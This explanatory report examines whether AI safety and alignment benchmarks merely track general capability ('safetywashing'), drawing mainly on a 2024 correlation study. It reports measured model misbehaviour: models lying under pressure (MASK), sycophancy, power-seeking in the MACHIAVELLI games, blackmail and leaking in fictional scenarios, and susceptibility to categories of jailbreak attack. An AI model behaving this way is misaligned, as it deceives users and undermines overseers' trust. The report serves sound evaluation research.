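# Alignment benchmark scores, general capability and safetywashing

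## What alignment scores, capability and scale mean here

Alignment benchmarks are standard tests of whether a language model behaves as people want it to. Developers and researchers publish the scores as evidence about safety. Many of these tests rank models in much the same order as tests of knowledge and reasoning. A higher score can therefore mean that a model has become safer, better at tests in general, or both. Critics use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

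*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests truthfulness with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a superstition or a popular misconception. The researchers asked four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020, what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest gave the true but useless answer that you smash a mirror, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In 2021 the largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if models learn false answers from human writing and larger models learn more of them. Still larger models have since reversed the trend, and scores now rise with size.

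If a new, larger model beats its predecessor on this test, it may have become less inclined to say false things, or it may just know more. *Representation Engineering* (2023) defines a truthful model as one that avoids asserting false statements, and an honest model as one that asserts what it thinks is true. Marking answers against the facts can't distinguish an ignorant model from a dishonest one, since both get the question wrong. The test also counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that gave this reply to all 817 questions would get a perfect score for truthfulness. This is why Lin and colleagues also recorded how informative the answers were.

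### Benchmarks and why their results rise together

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) distinguishes a benchmark score from the capability it is supposed to measure. For example, people mainly use a score on a set of mathematics problems to judge whether a system can do mathematics. The score can be a poor measure of that ability when the questions have leaked into the training data, when the answer key contains errors, or when a trivial rewording changes the result.

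To see whether two benchmarks rank models alike, researchers usually compute Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the models on each test and compare the ranks. Here are five invented models, with the rank in brackets (1 is the lowest score):

| Model | Reasoning test | Truthfulness test | Honesty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 (1) | 40 (2) | 62 (4) |
| B | 48 (2) | 38 (1) | 70 (5) |
| C | 60 (3) | 55 (3) | 55 (2) |
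| D | 71 (4) | 70 (4) | 58 (3) |
| E | 88 (5) | 72 (5) | 41 (1) |

With no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the gap between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Between reasoning and truthfulness, only A and B swap places, so the squared gaps add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Between reasoning and honesty, the gaps are 3, 3, 1, 1 and 4, so the squares add up to 36 and the correlation is 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. Only the order counts, so the first correlation would stay at 0.9 if E's truthfulness score went from 72 to 99. Many papers print 0.9 as 90%, but it is not a percentage of anything.

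These correlations are high between capability tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on a public leaderboard in July 2026 that had scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks. The benchmarks ranged from graduate-level science questions to paid professional work. Every pair correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. Psychologists have reported the same pattern in human test-takers for more than a century.

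Kearns's account of training suggests why language models tend to improve at many tasks at once. A model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Internet text contains arithmetic, legal argument, history and gossip, so getting better at predicting it tends to help with many kinds of task. The predictions improve steadily as developers add parameters, text and computation in the right proportions, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law.

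When scores move together like this, one number can stand in for most of them. The standard choice is the first principal component. Researchers rescale every test so that the average model scores zero and each test has the same spread, then find the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the models furthest apart. A model's value on that sum is its capabilities score. If all the tests correlate positively, all the weights have the same sign and the component behaves much like an overall average. In Zhu's data it accounts for 79.4% of the variation. It would account for one twelfth, about 8%, with twelve unrelated tests, and about 81% with twelve tests if every pair correlated at exactly 0.79.

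*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds nearly the same result, with one factor explaining 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. But its scores came from the same leaderboard operator as Zhu's, so this is weaker confirmation than it looks.

General capability here means what scores on many knowledge and reasoning tests have in common. Some researchers doubt that a single number is enough to describe it. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Zhu's data favour one factor on the usual statistical rule, yet several factors together predicted a withheld benchmark better than a single index did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best. Even *A Rosetta Stone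 for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on one capability scale and finds that it predicts benchmark scores well, notes that one number cannot fully describe a model. It cites a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, that combines strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics. A safety score could therefore be unrelated to the first component and still reflect some narrower skill.

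### Size, computation and capability

In this literature, "scale" can mean either a model's parameter count or its training computation. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, which training sets. Training computation is the amount of arithmetic that training takes. Where no published figure exists, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) estimates it as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The two measures can rank models differently. By this formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 7.2 × 10²³ operations, three times as many as the 2.4 × 10²³ needed for a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens.

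Capability depends on more than a model's size. On the capabilities scores that Ren and colleagues computed, where zero is the average of the models they compared, Meta's Llama-3 8B Instruct scores 1.10. Falcon 40B Instruct, with five times the parameters, scores 0.54, and Llama-2 7B Chat, an earlier Meta model almost the same size as Llama-3 8B, scores −1.86. Better data and training methods can evidently substitute for extra parameters.

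The link is much tighter within one family of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that its capability measures rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation, so each tenfold increase in computation produces roughly the same gain. Comparing models by size across families, or among the newest systems, is often impossible because developers do not publish parameter counts. Zhu used release date instead, which accounted for about half of the variation in his leading factor.

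### What a model knows and what it tends to do

To measure honesty separately from knowledge, a test must also establish what the model "believes". Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) do this in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first prompt the model with a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. Then they ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. If the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief, they count it as a lie. They score accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the facts.

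Across 27 models, training computation had a Spearman correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty, so models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but also to lie more under pressure. The scoring method may explain some of the negative correlation, since a model with no consistent belief cannot be scored as lying, and weak models presumably have fewer consistent beliefs.

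Later results differ on whether more capable models are more honest. *DeepSight* (2026) reports that open models of up to 30 billion parameters, and the light "Flash" versions of commercial ones, score lower than larger models on MASK and two other honesty tests, by as much as 0.19 on MASK. In a Dutch-language evaluation, *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5 had the highest score for factuality (0.76) and the lowest for honesty (0.14). The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty. Across all the models tested, however, the factuality and honesty scores rose together slightly. The relationship between capability and honesty seems to depend on the models and the test, so it would be unwise to infer one score from the other.

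The general term for the honesty side of this contrast is propensity. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a system can do, its capability, from what it tends to do, its propensity. They also find "propensity" less loaded than "alignment". In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) add a difference in mathematical form. More of a capability helps, or at least never hurts, while a system can have too little or too much of a propensity.

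Their example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The average payoffs are 10, 15 and 5 dollars. An overly cautious model takes the first option, a reckless one takes the third, and only a model with a moderate attitude to risk takes the second, which has the highest average payoff. All three models could calculate the averages correctly. A benchmark that awards more points for more of a trait will mismeasure a propensity like this, because a moderate amount is best.

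Tests of ethics can be divided in the same way. Some measure whether a model recognises the moral considerations in an everyday situation, which is knowledge. Others measure sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever answer the user prefers. In the 2024 study, Ren and colleagues call the distinction helpful but warn readers never to rely on it without measuring. That seems right to me, because a label such as "propensity test" describes what the designers intended to measure, and the scores may still correlate with capability.

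### Three meanings of alignment

In industry practice, alignment often means doing what users prefer. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by having people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. People like correct and competent answers, so preference scores will partly measure capability, almost regardless of what else they measure.

Alignment can also mean avoiding harm, for example by refusing to help with a weapon, telling the user the truth, or judging loan applicants without regard to race. This can conflict with user preference, because a user who wants help with a weapon prefers a model that gives it.

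A separate line of research uses "alignment" to mean matching a population's views. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gave models questions from American opinion polls and compared their answers with those of the people polled. Such questions have no correct answer, and the target is a spread of answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates this with an invented city deciding about car-free streets, where 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change. A model matches the city if it gives those answers in those proportions. Under the formal definition in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), the model is as likely as the reference population to give each response to a given prompt.

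In this report, opinion alignment means how closely a model matches a population's survey answers, and cultural alignment means how closely it matches the values of a country or language community. A high score on either is not obviously good. Santurkar and colleagues point out that some groups hold racist views, and that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. They describe their dataset as a probe and ask developers not to optimise for it indiscriminately.

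Alignment scores measure different things depending on whether the prompt names a population. Default alignment is how well the model's answers match a population's when the prompt names none. Simulation ability, which many papers call steerability, is how well they match when the prompt tells the model to answer as, for example, a Democrat or a Dane. Simulation is a skill, because the model has to know what Danes think and follow the instruction. Default alignment isn't necessarily a skill, since a model may match a population because its training text happened to lean the same way. A very capable model that always recommended a broad expansion of car-free streets would match the invented city badly, however much it knew about the residents.

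Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) argue in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that neither property implies the other. They trained models towards one side of a series of disagreements about cultural values. The models soon favoured that side by default, and with more training they also became worse at answering for the other side on request. In most of these failures, the model no longer recognised which answer expressed the requested view ("can't"). In fewer, it recognised the answer but gave the other one ("won't"). Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged, which is fairly direct evidence that the two can change separately.

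The border between alignment and capability is less sharp in practice. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) ask a model, in Danish but without mentioning Denmark, to imagine the replies of ten random people, and treat the result as default alignment. Imagining those replies surely takes some knowledge of what people think.

The first question is whether scores on safety benchmarks track general capability, as about half of those in the 2024 study did. The second is whether anything remains of a model's opinion or cultural alignment after controlling for capability, for instance with a partial correlation, which removes the effect of a third measure from two others before comparing them. Simulation ability is a skill, so its scores should shrink the most under this control. We have no such expectation for default alignment, in either direction.

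## The 2024 study that correlated safety benchmarks with capability

Until 2024, researchers mostly relied on intuition to decide whether a safety problem would shrink as models became more capable. For example, a larger model might absorb the prejudices in human writing more faithfully, but a more capable model should also understand prejudice better, so people could simply tell it not to be prejudiced. Ren and colleagues set out opposing arguments like these for most areas of AI safety and labelled them "dubious". They then measured which safety benchmarks correlate with capability and found that about half do.

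Ren and colleagues presented the study at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. They tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so their figures describe that period. A later audit, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), covers 56 benchmarks and 53 models. The largest open model it covers has 685 billion parameters.

The conference version of the study covers 22 chat models and 24 base models, and a longer preprint covers 26 chat models and 27 base models. Chat models have learned to hold conversations and follow instructions, while base models have only learned to continue text. Most results are similar in the two versions, and the preprint has fuller tables.

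### From benchmark scores to a capabilities score

The 26 chat models in the preprint come from eight developers and range from 0.5 to 180 billion parameters. Eight belong to a single series, Alibaba's Qwen1.5. Ren and colleagues left out closed commercial models, partly because the probabilities these models assign to possible answers are hard to obtain. When they added OpenAI's GPT-4o in a side analysis, it scored clearly above every open model, so even in 2024 the panel did not include the strongest systems.

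They ran each model on twelve capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions, logic and common-sense reasoning. The scores form a matrix with one row per model and one column per benchmark, which is 26 by 12 for the chat models. They standardised each column. For example, on a test with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a score of 75 becomes 1.5. Without this step, tests with widely spread scores would count for more than the rest.

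Next they found the first principal component, which supplies a weight for each test. A model's capabilities score is

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where z₁ to z₁₂ are its standardised results and the squares of the weights add up to 1. If all twelve weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5. This makes the published scores easier to read. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, the top chat model, has 4.85, so it sits roughly 1.4 standard deviations above the average of the panel. Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat, at the bottom with −7.56, sits a little over two below. The scores are relative, and a different panel would give the same model a different number.

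Ren and colleagues say in the conference version that they derived the weights from rank correlations between the benchmarks because a few outlying models can distort ordinary correlations.

The first component accounts for 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models. The chat-model figure follows almost directly from how strongly the tests correlate. If every pair among b tests had correlation r, the first component would account for (1 + (b − 1)r)/b of the variation. The twelve capability tests have an average correlation of 0.675 among chat models, which gives (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70.2%.

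Ren and colleagues then tested the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing scores where necessary so that a higher number meant a safer model. They computed Spearman's rank correlation between each benchmark's scores and the capabilities score, and call the result the capabilities correlation.

They also correlated each safety score with training computation, which they could look up or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. This isn't independent evidence, because computation and the capabilities score rank models in nearly the same order (their correlation is 96.5% for base models). But unlike the capabilities score, computation doesn't depend on anyone's choice of capability tests.

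### How high is high?

Ren and colleagues compare their correlations with two reference points. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions exams, test much the same thing and correlate at 81.5%. Pairs of capability tests correlate at 67.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. The researchers argue that if a safety benchmark correlates with capability about as well as capability tests correlate with each other, it isn't very distinct from them. They count any correlation below 40% as low.

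The study doesn't derive its 40% threshold from anything. The threshold happens to be close to the correlation (about 39%) at which a conventional significance test on 26 independent models would start to reject chance as an explanation.

The 67.5% yardstick is also a little too low, because it compares individual tests with each other, and each has its own quirks and noise. The capabilities correlation tends to be higher because it compares a test with a composite of twelve, in which much of the noise averages out. A fairer yardstick is how well the twelve capability tests correlate with the composite. For chat models, the average is 83%. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, is at 83.2%, and MATH, a set of competition problems, is lowest at 61.5%. Even this comparison slightly favours the capability tests, since each is part of the composite.

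### The results

The table gives the main results for chat models. A positive number means that more capable models score as safer, and a negative number means they score as less safe.

| Area | Benchmark | A higher score means | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | better-rated conversations | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| | Chatbot Arena | more votes from users | 62.1% | 61.5% |
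| Machine ethics | ETHICS | more correct moral judgements | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| | MACHIAVELLI | fewer harmful choices in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| | Sycophancy | less repeating of the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | fewer biased answers | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | less preference for stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| | Discrim-Eval | smaller gaps between groups | 33.2% | 34.2% |
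| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | fewer misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | more correct science answers | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| | QuALITY | better reading of long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Older robustness tests | ANLI | more correct answers to tricky questions | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| | AdvGLUE | more correct answers to altered text | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| | AdvGLUE++ | the same, with stronger alterations | 45.8% | 48.5% |
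| Jailbreak resistance | Prompts written by people | more failed attacks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| | Prompts written by another model | more failed attacks | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| | Automatically optimised text | more failed attacks | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, biology | fewer correct answers | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| | WMDP, chemistry | fewer correct answers | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| | WMDP, cybersecurity | fewer correct answers | −86.0% | −85.7% |

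The large negative correlations at the bottom are for WMDP, a set of exam questions that stand in for knowledge useful in building weapons or attacking computers. Ren and colleagues invert its accuracy, so a model that answers more questions correctly gets a lower safety score. More capable models know more biology, so this inversion makes the correlation negative. Without it, the correlation for biology would be +87.5%. In that sense WMDP is a capability test with its sign reversed, and we can't infer from its correlation whether a model would help someone do harm.

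This isn't a defect in WMDP, which is meant to test methods that suppress dangerous knowledge. A model that had lost this knowledge and kept the rest would break the pattern by scoring high on both capabilities and WMDP, a result a developer can't get by making a model larger.

#### Preference and oversight

MT-Bench consists of 80 conversation questions, and a language model marks the replies in a way meant to match human preferences. Its correlation with the capabilities score is 78.7%, well above the 67.5% average between two capability tests. Among base models the correlation is 64.2%, and some of the best base models outscore many chat models on this test of conversation. Ren and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of alignment with human preferences largely measure capability. The evidence for this is good for MT-Bench but weaker for Chatbot Arena, whose correlation of 62.1% is below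 the average and rests on fewer models, because the site did not list all 26. However, Chatbot Arena's correlation is at least as high as that of MATH, which is a capability test.

GPQA and QuALITY are on the list because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. GPQA consists of hard graduate-level science questions, which its designers hoped would help them study how experts can get reliable answers from systems that know more than the experts do. But when a model takes the test alone, there is no oversight, and the score measures how well it answers science questions. Ren and colleagues count GPQA as a capability benchmark in the conference version of the study and as a safety benchmark in another version, which shows how loosely the label "safety benchmark" can be applied.

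#### Truthfulness depends on the marking

The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has a correlation with capability of 81.2% among chat models, about as high as MMLU's, and 69.7% among base models.

Ren and colleagues also had the models write their own answers and GPT-4o judge them. When GPT-4o marked only whether an answer was true, the correlation for chat models fell to 32.8%, which counts as low. This score also rewards models that decline to answer, which weak models can do too. When Ren and colleagues multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, the correlation rose to 72.9%. The questions are the same in all three cases, so a developer could describe TruthfulQA as independent of capability or as nearly identical with it, depending on the marking rule.

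The correlation with capability varies even more within HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise made-up content. Among chat models, it is about 89% for dialogues and 18.4% for question answering. Tests grouped under a single label such as "truthfulness" can therefore differ widely in how closely they track capability.

#### Bias

All three bias tests in the table fall below the 40% line. BBQ describes a situation and asks, for example, which of two people committed a crime. In the ambiguous version, the description doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks someone is guessing, possibly from a stereotype. CrowS-Pairs checks whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to the alternatives. Discrim-Eval has the model make decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or an organ transplant, and compares the outcomes by age, gender and race.

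In BBQ's other version, however, the description contains the answer. The model only has to read carefully, and the correlation with capability is 76.8%. BBQ includes these questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, but some developers have reported the results as safety scores. Winogender, another test of gender bias, has a correlation of 75.6%, so not all bias tests are independent of capability.

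### Moral knowledge and moral behaviour

The clearest contrast in the study is between ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI. In ETHICS, a model judges everyday situations by ordinary moral standards. MACHIAVELLI records how much a model seeks power and causes harm when it chooses actions in text-based adventure games. Their correlations with general capability are 82.2% and −49.9%, respectively.

This is roughly what one would expect if the first measured knowledge and the second measured propensity. Sycophancy fits the pattern too, with a capability correlation of −66.8% for chat models and −65.6% for base models. A model has to work out which answer the user prefers before it can repeat that answer, and a more capable model may be better at this.

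The link between knowledge tests and high correlations is at best a tendency, since the study contains exceptions in both directions. All five parts of ETHICS test moral knowledge, but their correlations with capability among chat models range from 75.0% for questions about utilitarianism to 38.8% for questions about duties, which would count as low. In the opposite direction, one cybersecurity benchmark tests behaviour by recording whether a model refuses to assist with attacks, yet its correlation with capability among chat models is 40.4%.

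Ren and colleagues call any correlation with capability below 40% "low", including negative ones, so they describe the correlations for MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy as low. This makes sense if the only worry is safetywashing, since scaling up a model can't raise a score that scaling lowers. But sycophancy's correlation of −66.8% is strong, which makes the score as unsuitable as one at +66.8% for someone who wants to measure sycophancy independently of capability.

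MACHIAVELLI has a further problem. Its scores differ little between models, so a rank correlation may rest on very small gaps.

### Robustness, old and new

A robust model keeps behaving properly when someone tries to make it fail. Older robustness tests check this by altering text. AdvGLUE, for example, adds typing errors, substituted words and irrelevant sentences to questions from GLUE, an ordinary language benchmark. If these alterations tested something separate from capability, AdvGLUE should correlate with capability less than GLUE does. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 61.7% for the parts of GLUE that AdvGLUE uses and 65.5% for AdvGLUE, so the alterations had not made the test more distinct from capability. The stronger alterations in AdvGLUE++ lowered the correlation to 45.8%.

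Newer tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model produce content it should refuse. The study combined 410 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, with three kinds of attack. Among chat models, the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was negative for all three, between −28.4% and −42.8%, so more capable models tended to be no harder to jailbreak.

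Among base models, the same correlations range from −61.5% to −79.2%. Base models have not been trained to refuse, so presumably those able to carry out a harmful request tend to do so. Chat training weakened the correlation considerably. Developers can change how a safety score relates to capability through training, which is one reason to analyse base and chat models separately.

Image-recognition models show the same split. The researchers measured their capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Scores on a set of naturally difficult photographs have a 97.9% correlation with ImageNet accuracy, while resistance to deliberately calculated pixel changes has a correlation of −41.8%.

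Intuition gives no reason to expect this split between the older tests and the jailbreaks. One can reasonably argue that robustness differs from general ability because it concerns rare cases, or that it amounts to the same thing because it is simply good generalisation, but neither argument explains why the two kinds of test would correlate differently with capability. From examples like this, Ren and colleagues draw the strong conclusion that alignment theory, by which they mean abstract reasoning from large-scale risks to research priorities, is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research.

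The study's evidence supports a narrower claim, that verbal arguments are poor at predicting which existing benchmarks will correlate with capability. Many of those arguments concern future systems, which no benchmark in the study tests. The researchers point out that if dangerous edge cases persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. In that case, the argument for worrying about the edge cases could still be right.

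The study also tested how strictly models follow explicit rules. IFEval, which uses checkable instructions such as word counts, has a 57.8% correlation with capability. RuLES tests whether models keep rules in simple scenarios. Its correlation with capability is 41.6% on basic questions, but drops to 16.1% when the user tries to talk the model into breaking a rule. As with jailbreaks, resisting such a user seems to require something that capability doesn't provide.

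### Calibration: one property and two scores

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is useful for safety because it lets people tell when to rely on the model. It is also the best worked example in the study, because the mathematics shows exactly how capability affects a safety score.

Suppose a model is correct with probability p and always states the same confidence c. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. A correct answer contributes (1 − c)², and a wrong one contributes c², so

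Brier score = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term, (p − c)², is the squared calibration error. The second, p(1 − p), is the refinement term, which depends only on how often the model is right. When confidence varies, the same split holds at each confidence level, and each term becomes an average over the levels. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the averaged first term, so it excludes refinement.

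Here are three invented models:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | RMS calibration error | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 because A is more accurate. C's confidence is 30 points too low, yet it gets a better Brier score than B. Using Brier scores to rank these models by calibration would therefore put a badly calibrated model ahead of a perfectly calibrated one.

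The effect is very strong in real models. Ren and colleagues compute the Brier score over all the answer options, which changes the values but leaves the same problem. For this analysis, they correlate each score with accuracy on the same questions rather than with the capabilities score, and again reverse the signs so that higher means better calibrated. For chat models on MMLU, the correlation with accuracy is 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error. For image models on ImageNet, the figures are 98.5% and 15.2%.

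RMS calibration error correlates more strongly with capability on the other two question sets. The correlation is 38.6% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 47.9% on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. Of the three sets, only PIQA is above the study's own threshold. The researchers also tried temperature tuning, a standard correction that makes a model more or less confident overall. After tuning, the correlations were −8.2% on MMLU, 31.0% on MedQA and −7.0% on PIQA. The Brier score's correlation was much higher in every case, staying above 83%.

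The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model. If accuracy stays the same, the refinement term hardly changes, so a better score indicates better calibration. When researchers compare different models, however, the score can mostly measure knowledge rather than safety.

### Where the two versions disagree

Most results barely change between the preprint and the conference paper. In the conference paper, Ren and colleagues report capability correlations of 0.80 for ETHICS, 0.83 for TruthfulQA and −0.73 for sycophancy, all within about 0.06 of the preprint's figures. Two other results have opposite signs in the two versions.

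For MACHIAVELLI, the conference version reports correlations between +0.46 and +0.55 and states that power-seeking decreases as models become more capable. The preprint reports nearly the same values, but negative. Both versions are meant to count higher scores as safer, so a difference in convention does not explain the reversed sign, and one of them probably contains an error. For the ambiguous BBQ questions, the correlation for chat models is +0.29 in one version and −37.3% in the other, although the two versions agree in sign for base models. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, it would be unwise to cite either benchmark as evidence that a risk grows or shrinks with capability. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI still differ, but less than opposite signs would suggest, because ETHICS correlates strongly with capability and MACHIAVELLI moderately.

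The preprint and the conference version also differ on calibration. The conference version's appendix reports that Brier scores get slightly worse as capabilities scores rise, which is hard to reconcile with the preprint's near-perfect correlation between Brier score and accuracy.

In the conference version, but not the preprint, Ren and colleagues also split their capability tests into mathematics, knowledge and common sense and recomputed the correlations for each. ETHICS has a correlation of 61.8% with mathematics, 83.1% with knowledge and 85.0% with common sense. AdvGLUE has a correlation of 37.0% with mathematics and 70.8% with knowledge, so it would count as low if "capability" meant mathematics alone. The mathematics group has only two tests, though, and noise may account for some of the difference. The three parts of WMDP have correlations between −93% and −96% with knowledge, as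 one would expect from a set of exam questions. Sycophancy has a strong negative correlation with all three capability groups.

The researchers also checked the effect of leaving out one capability test at a time. No omission had more than a small effect on the distribution of capabilities scores for base models, but one had a medium effect for chat models. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check doesn't show how much the safety correlations would change.

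Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the study's last-named author, helped create four of the benchmarks it examines: ETHICS, MACHIAVELLI, HarmBench and WMDP. Of these, the study finds only ETHICS liable to safetywashing.

### What the researchers recommend

The preprint ends with three recommendations. The first is that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation. This takes little extra work once the capabilities scores exist, because the designer only has to run the new benchmark on the same models.

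Ren and colleagues also recommend designing benchmarks that don't correlate with capability in the first place. They doubt that rules for using existing tests, such as comparing safety methods only on the same model, would last. Early work on robustness in image recognition used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, they note, but later work drifted away from them. They prefer measures with the control built in, such as RMS calibration error, which is in effect the Brier score without the refinement term. Their MASK benchmark, published the following year, applies the same idea to honesty. No leading model for which they report results was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

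The third recommendation is that developers should not claim improved safety unless they have made differential progress, meaning more than general capability gains would bring. They should not present benchmarks that are highly correlated with capability as evidence of such progress. They should also recheck the correlations when training methods change, because an old correlation may no longer hold for a new kind of model, as the difference between base and chat models on jailbreaks shows.

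In the conference version, Ren and colleagues make two recommendations that seem to conflict. They want benchmarks to have low correlations with capability, but they also want new safety methods to raise those correlations. They reason that if a training method ties a safety property to capability, the property will improve in later models without special effort, and researchers can turn to problems that scale won't solve. For example, they say, training on human feedback linked the reduction of toxic language to scale, which earlier methods had struggled to do.

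*Safetywashing* also states that a high correlation with capability doesn't make a test worthless. WMDP scores track capability closely, for example, but it is still useful to know that hazardous knowledge grows with capability.

A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either. Ren and colleagues note that it may come from a flaw in the dataset, such as too few questions to detect small improvements, or from measuring something else. A test that scored models at random would pass the 40% threshold because its correlation would be near zero. MoralChoice, one of the moral tests in the preprint, shows a more realistic way for this to happen. Its correlation among chat models is a moderate 46.7%, but most models score around 100%, so there is little difference between their scores for capability or anything else to explain.

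## What a correlation across models can and cannot show

In the 2024 study, scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had a correlation of about 0.8 with capabilities scores across 26 chat models. That correlation has several possible explanations, and whether the benchmark is a good measure of safety or a useless one depends on which is right.

### Why a safety score might track capability

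The test may measure capability under another name. Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for the belief that two things differ because their names do. Ren and colleagues suspect that this fallacy occurs in parts of safety research, partly for social reasons. People tend to count anything a safety team publishes as safety research, companies want to look responsible, and grant applicants have a reason to describe capability work as safety work.

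Alternatively, greater capability may make models safer. A model that understands instructions better may follow safety instructions better. In that case the test measures safety, and safety improves as models become more capable.

Money could also produce the correlation. A rich developer can afford more computation and a larger safety team, so its models would do well on both scores even if neither affected the other.

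Time could also produce a correlation between safety scores and capability. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post accompanying *Safetywashing*, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer. Their developers could presumably draw on more safety research. The commenter added that if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, scores on the hazardous-knowledge tests would start to correlate positively with capability, even though the tests hadn't changed.

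If developers' budgets produce the correlation between capability and safety, it should shrink among models from the same developer. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using 41 models from 12 developers. They measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, and safety with one test of resistance to jailbreaks and another of whether models avoid blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios. Within the six developers that had at least four models, the correlations between capability and safety varied in sign and averaged 0.26 for jailbreaks and −0.14 for the scenarios. The correlations across all 41 models were already weak (0.34 and −0.16), so there was little correlation for budgets to explain. After adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for roughly 57% of the variation in jailbreak ranks and 34% in scenario ranks,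 so the developer seems to matter more than capability on these tests.

The time explanation is harder to check because release date and capability are closely linked, as in Zhu's leaderboard data. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) covers 72 models and finds that newer ones commit fewer safety violations, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate. The decline was consistent for Claude and GPT models but weaker or irregular for Gemini and Qwen. If the field's general progress drove the trend, the families should improve roughly together.

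The same researchers also fitted a regression on size, release date and model family for the open models, which is the right kind of analysis for separating these explanations. Model family explained almost none of the variation that remained after accounting for size and date. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that Llama models had high violation rates even at 70 billion parameters.

None of these comparisons can show whether a test measures capability itself or a different property that capability causes. In both cases, the score rises with capability in every company and every year. To distinguish the two, researchers need an experiment or a second measure of the property. For example, they could teach a model more facts and nothing else. If its truthfulness score rose but it lied just as often under pressure, the score would be measuring knowledge.

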